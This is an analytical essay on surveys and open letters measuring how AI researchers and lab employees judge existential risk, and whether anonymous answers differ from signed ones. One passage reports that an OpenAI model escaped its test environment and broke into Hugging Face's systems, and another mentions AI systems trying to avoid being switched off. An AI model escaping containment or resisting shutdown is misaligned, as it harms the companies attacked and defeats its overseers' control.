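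The experiment involved 500 young married men in Riyadh, who attended sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The experimenters then told half of the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between taking a small gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

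| Outcome | Not told | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home a few months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1% | 6% |

The difference in how many wives actually had jobs outside the home was small and could have been due to chance. But telling men a single number changed a decision that mattered to their families, and the effects were still visible months later. Because the experimenters chose at random whom to tell, they could conclude, as they could not have from a survey alone, that the men's beliefs about their neighbours were part of what held them back.

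Kardosh and Sklar report a similar result with a weaker outcome. Participants who learned the true size of a minority were more supportive of policies to promote diversity than those who relied on their own overestimates.

The effect of a correction among AI researchers is less clear. The Saudi men learned about people like themselves, whose opinion of them mattered. Researchers who learned that more or fewer colleagues were worried than they had thought might speak more freely, but they might also change their minds. A colleague's opinion about AI is evidence about AI in a way that a neighbour's opinion about working wives isn't evidence about one's own wife. If public statements changed after a correction, an investigator would need a second anonymous survey to tell whether researchers had changed their minds or were just speaking more freely.

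### What predictions add to a gap

Suppose 40% of a laboratory's members say anonymously that catastrophe is a serious risk, but only 20% say so in public. The gap of −20 points suggests that some members hide their worry, but it doesn't show whether they misjudge one another. If members predict, on average, that the anonymous result will be 22%, they have been taking one another's public statements at face value, and publishing the survey might be enough to start a more honest conversation. If their average prediction is 40%, they already know what their colleagues think, and something else is keeping them quiet. If 60% had called the risk serious in public, an average prediction of 58% would suggest that members were again taking public statements at face value, this time overestimating their colleagues' worry.

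Predictions near the middle of the scale are harder to interpret. In this laboratory, a prediction of 45% might reflect a slight overestimate or no knowledge at all. Asking members about several other subjects, including some with documented answers, would show how far off their guesses usually are.

Predictions of colleagues' survey answers can't replace a record of what researchers say in public. In 2022, NLP researchers accurately guessed how their colleagues would answer a survey question about catastrophe, so they weren't making a large shared mistake about those answers. They could still have been expressing more or less concern in public than in the survey, with all their colleagues well aware of it.

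## What do AI researchers say about risk when answers are anonymous?

Several surveys since 2023 have asked AI researchers about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The results seem to conflict. In one survey, half the respondents put the probability of such a disaster at 5% or more, while in another only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Most of these surveys were also less anonymous than they appear.

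### The 2023 survey of AI authors

In October 2023, the organisation AI Impacts ran the best-known survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers emailed everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the deadline. In a fourth question, all respondents were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

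| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from "future AI advances" within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, given machines that outperform people at everything | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

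The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the people who were asked about loss of control gave higher answers on average. The two means have standard errors of about 1.0 and 0.6 points, so chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. People may have given higher answers because a specific cause is easier to imagine.

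The fourth question lowered estimates instead. It asked respondents to assume that such powerful machines exist, which should raise estimates if anything, but the mean was only 9%, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among five boxes. The format alone may have moved the average by 7 points or more, as much as many of the sensitivity biases that list experiments have found.

When Grace and colleagues asked the first two questions in 2022, the medians were the same. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in late 2025 that the results were "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the first question, and in November 2026 it still used the 2023 results to represent human researchers.

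### Agreeing that a risk matters and is overstated

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked experts about their reasons instead of their probabilities. The survey received 111 responses from about 1,090 people emailed, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

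A researcher who puts the risk at 2% might think, without contradiction, that it deserves professional attention and that people who say 50% are exaggerating. Many of the AI Impacts respondents may have held a similar view. About 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

Field also found that the least worried experts tended to know the least about ideas from AI safety research. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all try to do certain things, such as avoid being switched off. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation between knowing this term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worry may also lead people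 to read more about the subject. Or people may pick up both the term and their opinions from colleagues. Researchers who have never heard the term may also have been influenced by colleagues, in their case ones who don't take the subject seriously.

Safety researchers were much less likely than academics or industry staff to call the risks overstated, but the survey included only about ten of them, and most had taken part in the fellowship that funded it.

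### People who work on the danger

The highest estimates come from people who have made AI risk their career. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed the organisers to publish their answers, the median was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so some respondents may have included nuclear war or engineered diseases. People who think these risks are tiny also have little reason to lead organisations that try to reduce them, so the median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

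The same caution applies to a study by researchers in Australia and the United States, in which 272 experts on AI risk put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI in the next five years at 10% or more (University of Queensland, 2026). According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all but three had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine reported working at a frontier AI company. A catastrophe needn't mean extinction, and cyberattacks were among the experts' top priorities. The study used the Delphi format, in which experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Any agreement at the end may therefore partly result from what they learned from one another.

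### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey from June and July 2024 that avoided probabilities. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but their analysis uses only the 4,260 completed responses, about 4% of those invited.

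One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. On a separate question, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater.

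The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. The example given for disempowerment is a worry about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asked about. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers. Adding the vaguer categories of "advanced AI" and "safety" would bring the total to at most 12%, so most researchers still named something else.

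### How 3% and 5% can both be right

A researcher might be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation and put the chance of extinction at 5%. This person would say 5% if AI Impacts asked for a probability, but may well say misinformation if the London team asked for one worry, and that answer wouldn't reveal the 5% estimate. If every researcher thought this way, the median estimate would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

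The 2023 survey contains evidence that many researchers do think this way. Grace and colleagues asked roughly half of their respondents how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Of these, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Yet more than 30% thought that even the lowest-rated development deserved substantial or extreme concern. These respondents came from the sample whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

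Some people would multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and for them even a 1% chance of extinction might outweigh everything else. Others worry most about what they expect to happen, or about what they could do something about. The London question doesn't separate these ways of worrying, so almost any set of probabilities could produce its result. For example, every researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, or 97% of them could put it at zero.

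Ananya Karanam, a member of the London team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam is right that few researchers put this threat first, but someone can be concerned about several things at once. Headline writers overstated concern in the 2023 survey by reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Only half gave a figure that high, and the question also covered disempowerment. Grace accepts that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

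### Objections to the questions

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, partly because it didn't specify how extinction would happen.

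The results answer some of this criticism. The three questions about extinction don't require the assumption Dietterich disputes, and they produced higher averages than the question that does. The highest average was for the one that names loss of control as the cause, though without much detail. Grace adds that half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before the survey first mentioned extinction.

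A more serious problem is that people may have no stable probability to report. In the October 2025 journal version of their article, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format. The lower figures came from people who first saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

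Grace doubts that this explains the 5%. In AI Impacts' reply to critics, she points out that people who mean a tiny fraction of a percent would probably enter 0 or 1. That is a good argument against rounding errors, but a weaker one against the possibility that respondents had no figure in mind and chose 5% because it sounds small but not negligible. Grace also notes that people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, which makes it less likely that reflection would lower the numbers.

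O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because doing so treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides the variety of their concerns. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they are still useful, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false.

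### Objections about who pays and who replies

Critics also told Scientific American that AI Impacts takes money from funders linked to effective altruism, some of whom have also supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased. It is hard to see how the funders could have changed people's answers, though they could more easily have affected which questions the survey included. The same is true of the London survey, which was part of a publicly funded project called Public Voices in AI, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. Its questions allow comparison with surveys of the British public.

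Non-response is a bigger concern, since 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't answer. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspects that junior people, who get fewer emails, were more likely to reply. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics.

On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If the true share in the field were 40%, researchers with this view would have to be about twice as likely to respond as the others to produce that result. The differences in response rates that AI Impacts could measure were smaller. Women responded at 66% of the overall rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%.

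Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, yet their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The median for people who had thought about it a lot was 9%. (In one table in the original preprint, 71% of this second group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, which can't be right if their median for that outcome was 5%, as another table shows.) The 5% overall median therefore isn't explained by people who took part because they were worried, although the absence of people like Dietterich, who stay away because they dislike the questions, could still raise it somewhat.

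Grace makes a similar criticism of the London survey, which had a lower response rate and whose authors don't report trying to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

### Who could have traced the answers?

| Survey | Protection | Run by | Funded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Confidential | AI Impacts, with academic co-authors | Open Philanthropy; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
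| Field, 2025 | Apparently anonymous | Severin Field | ERA Fellowship |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Not stated, probably confidential | University College London | UK Research and Innovation programme |

AI Impacts promised its survey respondents confidentiality rather than anonymity. It sent them private links, paid them, and compared them with people who hadn't replied, so it could evidently tell who had taken part. It promised to anonymise the results, but under the consent text for the 2022 edition (AI Impacts, 2022), Grace would control the data, colleagues and contractors might see it, and the authorities could obtain it by lawful order.

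Field's survey comes closest to being anonymous. According to its consent form, it collected no personal information, although respondents did give their type of job. The London team describes a consent form and an ethics review but doesn't say whether anyone could link answers to email addresses. The summit's attendees could keep their answers out of the published results, but the organisers may still have known who wrote them.

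Some respondents notice who is asking. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, one reader recalled feeling uneasy about giving genuine probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers in the same field. The reader had also noticed giving unusually low estimates of how soon powerful AI would arrive when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. This is one person's memory, but it describes sensitivity bias in a survey and softening in conversation. A researcher who expects an investigator to be alarmed about AI might just as easily raise an estimate.

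The investigator matters even more when it is the respondent's employer. An AI company that asked its own staff about risk would also decide their pay and promotion. Staff might understate the danger to avoid seeming disloyal, or overstate it if the company advertises its concern about safety.

### How far researchers agree

AI researchers disagree widely about risk in these surveys. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, while one in ten put it at 25% or more. The surveys don't support the claim that researchers agree extinction is likely, or the claim that hardly any of them take it seriously. Researchers disagree so much that the field has no single view for its members to conform to, though particular laboratories may have one.

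Researchers agree more about what deserves attention. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now, and the survey's definition of that research covered far more than preventing extinction. False or inaccurate information ranks at or near the top of respondents' concerns in that survey, in the London team's multiple-choice question and in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of people who work with AI and language technology. Respondents' general outlook on AI varies much more between samples. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey.

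The AI Impacts, Field and London surveys all used direct questions about risk. None used a list experiment or randomized response, and none randomly varied how anonymous the answers were. Their estimates could therefore be too low if some researchers hid their worry, or too high if others exaggerated it.

The closest anyone came to testing this was in 2022, when Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction. Response rates were 8% or 9% whichever logos people saw. But Grace was trying to get more replies and didn't run it as a careful experiment, and she compared only response rates, not people's answers.

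## Do AI researchers' signed statements differ from their anonymous ones?

Without a survey that randomly assigns AI researchers to answer anonymously or under their names, people who suspect that researchers hide their views rely on weaker evidence, such as private conversations, comparisons between unrelated sets of estimates, signature lists, and what employees tell journalists. Most of this evidence concerns people who may be understating the danger, partly because understatement is easier to detect from these sources than overstatement.

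### An accusation of hidden alarm

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused people working on AI safety of hiding their wish for a halt to AGI development. They had discussed a halt with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and wrote that too many of these people privately wanted one, thought it politically impossible, and campaigned for something milder so that others would take them seriously. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or pause as its models become more capable. Safety researchers praised these policies much more loudly than they called for a halt, so Leahy and Alfour kept hearing that only a minority of the field wanted one.

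If Leahy and Alfour are right, people in the field sound less worried in public than in private. Most of the distortion would come from selective emphasis, although Leahy and Alfour called it lying. But they didn't count their conversations, and they didn't identify anyone who wanted a halt in private and denied it in public.

Some replies supported the accusation and others undercut it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose silence the essay had singled out, answered that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk. Another researcher would gladly have pressed a button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but didn't think it very important to get everyone to say so publicly. A third, who disputed the essay's account of what the field believed, thought that scaling policies enforced by a regulator could bring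 the risk below 5%, and that many of the accused also saw ways to reduce it without a halt.

The most popular reply on one forum objected to the word "lying". Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because $15 is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. By that standard, an investigator should count only the researchers who deny wanting a halt, not everyone who fails to mention one.

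A commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy described something like social pressure. The commenter believed that some of these people worried most about AI systems seizing control but talked to officials about AI-designed bioweapons because that danger sounded more plausible. They were also wary of newcomers who might speak more bluntly and discredit everyone else. The commenter admitted to not being closely involved and to guessing how common this was.

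Another commenter cited Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, who replied "I don't know" when a senator asked what risk AGI posed. The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's opinion, but was only guessing what that opinion was. Without a private statement from Matheny to compare with his public one, nobody can tell whether he was avoiding the question or was uncertain.

### The idea of a silent majority

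Sceptics of the risk can argue the opposite, that most researchers privately find talk of extinction absurd and leave the subject to an anxious minority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known sceptics. According to TIME's profile *Yann LeCun*, he has dismissed existential fears as "preposterous" and likened them to those of an "apocalyptic cult". His remarks aren't evidence that quieter colleagues agree.

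Some sceptics also run companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that in July 2026, on the day Meta's new chief scientist signed a letter about slowing AI development, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta employees could therefore have quoted one of the company's leaders whether or not they were worried about AI.

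The median anonymous answer in the 2023 survey of AI authors was 5%. If most researchers thought extinction preposterous, most answers should have been close to zero. The result is therefore evidence against a silent majority with that view, unless a great many researchers who find the question silly ignored it.

### Forty-four researchers and a list of public estimates

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was 40% and the median was 30%. The other question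 asked how likely such an outcome was because of a lack of technical safety research. The mean answer was 30% and the median was 20%.

A reader who kept a database of published estimates found that these results were higher than nine of the twelve estimates from named people or pairs of authors. Bensinger had expected a difference in this direction. He argued that someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank and may be blamed for starting a panic. Optimists might therefore publish their numbers while pessimists keep quiet.

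The reader who made the comparison also found a problem with this explanation. If fear had lowered the signed estimates, earlier anonymised surveys should have produced high figures too. The three earlier surveys all gave notably lower figures than Bensinger's: one at a conference in 2008, one of machine learning researchers by Grace and colleagues, and one in 2020 of people much like Bensinger's respondents. An organiser of the 2020 survey then reported in the discussion that its 75 respondents had a median of 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord had already published the same figure under his own name, though only for the next hundred years.

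Someone else in the discussion defended the original idea. This person argued that the 2008 survey was too old to count, that machine learning researchers reason differently from AI risk specialists, and that the less expert respondents to the 2020 survey might have deferred to an apparent consensus whose risk estimate was already lowered by people's caution in public. This is possible, since people who sincerely defer to a consensus would also do so anonymously. But it makes the theory very hard to test, because a high anonymous average would be explained by people hiding their worry in public, and a low one by that hiding having misled everyone else.

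The two surveys differed in several other ways.

| | Bensinger's survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 | 75 |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Outcome | A drastically worse future because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended | An existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse |
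| Form of answer | Any probability | A list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90% |

Bensinger's mean depends heavily on who answered. The five MIRI staff averaged 80%, and without them the mean falls to about 35%. The 22 people who named some other employer averaged 28%, only five points above the 2020 survey. The remaining 17 didn't name an employer and averaged 45%. They may have withheld it because their estimates were high, as Bensinger's theory would suggest, or some of them may have worked at MIRI. If five or six did, and answered as their colleagues had, that would explain the whole difference between 45% and 28%.

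The wording could have raised or lowered the results. The 2020 question included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised its figures. But Bensinger described the future's value as "drastically less than it could have been", which may sound more likely than "existential catastrophe". A list with many small probabilities also makes a small answer seem normal.

Bensinger also acknowledged that some respondents may have given higher answers because they knew he considered the risk high. Their answers were at best confidential, not anonymous, since he removed their names before publishing. Estimates that seem franker than the signed ones could therefore have been adjusted to suit him.

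Bensinger's survey is more useful as a check on impressions from private conversation. In 2017, after talking to another researcher, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a drastic loss from unsolved safety problems above 10%. In the survey, 11 of 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so on the closest question. Opinions may have changed in the four years between the prediction and the survey, but Bensinger accepted that the result cast some doubt on the prediction. Leahy and Alfour also relied on what people seemed to think in private, and their impression could be wrong by as much.

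### Signing without a name

Three open letters from AI employees let people sign anonymously.

| Letter | Signatures when counted | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | just over 450 | about half |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 | 267 (24%) |

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who criticise them over risks, which its signers believed ranged from inequality to human extinction. Four of the five current employees who signed withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. All six anonymous signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the only current employee to give a name worked at Google DeepMind. In a group this small, a split this uneven would occur about 9% of the time even if current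 and former employees were equally willing to be named. But the signers also stated that some of them feared retaliation, so there is little need to infer this group's motive from the numbers.

In "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The count in the table comes from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and by 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). The organisers verified that signatories worked where they said. The signatures show how many of these employees would support a cause only if the public couldn't see their names, but not how likely any of them thought AI was to cause extinction.

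The signers also accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Some people signed the July letter for a similar reason. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate.

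That letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Its signers warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A GitHub user called akrolsmir (2026) saved the full list on 28 July, the day of publication. Counting its anonymous entries by employer gives these totals:

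| Employer | Signatures | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

The distinction between named and anonymous signers is not quite exact, because the 867 "named" signers include a few who appear under a single name and an OpenAI employee listed under the online pseudonym Roon.

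If the organisers had required names, they would have lost at most the 267 anonymous signatures, so allowing anonymity raised the total by no more than 31%. The increase was probably smaller, because some of the anonymous signers would have signed openly if that were the only option.

Fear of an employer doesn't explain the pattern well. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and the company endorsed it, yet 128 of its employees withheld their names. They may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, journalists or future employers, or disliked publicity. Google's share of anonymous signers might be higher because the company didn't endorse the letter. But Meta's share was as low as OpenAI's, even though OpenAI endorsed the letter and Meta's chief executive was attacking talk of doom. Meta's figure comes from only 62 people, and any employees who felt unsafe there may not have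 signed at all.

Across the three letters, signers were most often anonymous when they were confronting their own employers and least often when two large employers had given their approval. We would expect this if people hide opinions that might harm them, but three letters are too few to establish it, especially since they also differ in subject and size, and one of them opposed the Pentagon.

Anonymous signatures can also reveal hidden support for a letter, but not hidden doubt. A supporter who fears being identified can sign anonymously, but someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and signs openly because the boss did looks like a sincere supporter. Pressure to sign was at least possible in July, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*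 (2026). The 267 anonymous signers are the least likely to have been showing off their concern, since they got no public credit.

### Why signatures are not a percentage

The share of employees who signed an open letter doesn't show how many of the others disagreed with it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a calculation that divides the number of signatures by headcounts from LinkedIn. It gives 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. Some of the more than 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter.

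The number of signatures on a letter doesn't measure what share of people agree with it. In a survey, an investigator knows who received the question and can count those who said "no", but the people who didn't sign a letter include opponents, people who disliked the wording, people who were afraid, and people who never saw it. The letter's total reached 1,324 within five days, according to Willison, a rise of 17%. It is unlikely that 17% more employees had come to agree with the letter in that time, and the rise probably came from more of them hearing about it.

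The choice of headcount is also arbitrary. The calculation divides Google's 199 signatures by about 10,200 people, but the signers came from across the company and included a security executive at Google Cloud. Dividing by the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives 0.1%, about a twentieth of the original figure.

A signature also doesn't show how worried the signer is. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause. The comments that 70 people added to the list vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that attempts at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.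 Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

The organisers needed wording that all of these people could accept. Nate Soares of MIRI called the result "softpedaling" because it didn't mention that some experts think AI will probably destroy civilisation. thezvi agreed that the text was deliberately ambiguous, but thought a stronger word such as "stop" would have lost many signatures. The letter understated the concern of signers like Gao and may have overstated that of signers like Kratzer. Any difference between the letter's wording and the results of an anonymous survey could therefore reflect this compromise as well as any fear of speaking openly.

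The comments weaken one version of Leahy and Alfour's complaint, at least for 2026. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, publicly called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal". Some employees evidently felt able to voice extreme alarm under their own names. But the comments don't show whether these employees had been hiding such alarm in 2023. They could have become more worried since, particularly after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, shortly before the letter appeared.

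### What employees tell journalists

In November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The report said many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

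The report is good evidence that such views exist inside these companies, but it can't show how common they are. LinkedIn lists about 16,000 employees at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Mills's two dozen sources would be about one in 650 of them even if they all worked there, and some were outsiders. People who talk to journalists about internal disputes are also likely to feel strongly, since an employee who sees no crisis has little reason to get in touch. The claim about "many employees" is itself a belief about what colleagues think, and other groups of experts have misjudged their colleagues' views by 20 points or more.

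The sources could speak without their employers finding out, but they might still have shaped their remarks to suit the reporter or to influence the companies' decisions.

The unnamed sources went only somewhat further in describing the danger than people who used their names. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, for example, who had written publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The difference was clearer in what the sources said about their bosses. If that pattern is general, a survey limited to the probability of catastrophe could show a small gap between anonymous and signed answers and miss a larger one in what employees say about their own companies.

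*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a marketing agency's poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. The poll is weak evidence because it counted anyone who had done this even once in their career, included concerns about accuracy or capability as well as safety, and didn't measure how often people exaggerate.

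### The size and sign of the gap

We can't estimate from this evidence how much signed statements differ from anonymous ones, because nobody has asked comparable researchers the same question both with and without their names. It is also unclear whether researchers on the whole sound more or less worried when they sign. The best-documented cases are of people holding back, such as the "Right to Warn" signers who feared retaliation, so some employees probably sound less worried in public than they are. But letters and leaks don't offer a similar way to count employees who are secretly unworried.

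Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 98 of them sign a letter about AI risk, roughly Anthropic's proportion. Perhaps 500 employees agree with the letter, but 402 of them didn't sign because they were afraid, disliked the wording or never saw it. Or perhaps only 60 agree, and the other 38 signed because the chief executive had. The list would have 98 signatures in either case, so readers couldn't tell from the count whether it understates or overstates how many employees agree.

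## Which audience would AI researchers be conforming to?

An employee who signs a letter because the chief executive did, and one who stays silent for fear of the same executive, are both adjusting to an audience. Blair and colleagues set out when people do this in what they call social reference theory. Under this theory, sensitivity bias occurs when all of the following are true, and not otherwise:

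- The respondent has an audience in mind. It can be a person, an organisation or the respondent's own conscience.
- The respondent thinks this audience can work out the answer, exactly or roughly.
- The respondent thinks the audience prefers a particular answer, or prefers no answer at all.
- The respondent expects that failing to give it would cost something, such as embarrassment, money or physical safety. The cost can fall on other people too.

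All of these conditions concern what the respondent believes. Staff who expect punishment may distort their answers even if their employer would never punish anyone. Disagreement alone isn't enough to distort answers, because a researcher whose colleagues all find talk of extinction silly has no reason to hide a high estimate unless the researcher expects them to hold it against people.

Blair and colleagues had surveys in mind, but the theory also fits public statements, which any audience can read. The gap between anonymous and public answers reflects only the influence of audiences that respondents think can see their public statements but not their anonymous answers. If respondents think an audience can see both, its influence may distort both equally, in which case the gap won't show the distortion.

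The table applies the theory to five audiences that might matter to AI researchers. The preferences in it are partly guesswork.

| Audience | Could it learn a survey answer? | Answer it seems to prefer, and the effect on stated risk | Cost of a different answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Yes, if they run the survey or the team is small | "The danger is real and we are handling it": lowers high estimates, may raise low ones | Influence, permission to speak to the media, job | First-hand accounts, mostly of holding back |
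| Academic peers | Rarely | Depends on the department: probably down where extinction talk seems unserious, up where it is the department's subject | Reputation, hiring | Scornful remarks, but little about actual penalties |
| AI safety community | Yes, if a member runs the survey | "The danger is grave", in measured words: raises low estimates, softens very high ones | Friends' respect, credibility | First-hand accounts of pressure both ways |
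| Funders | Perhaps, if they pay for the survey | Whatever justifies the work they fund: up or down | Grants | Indirect |
| Press and policymakers | Usually only the totals | Journalists want something striking, officials something they can act on: up or down | Hostile coverage, lost access | A few accounts, in both directions |

### Employers and their communications departments

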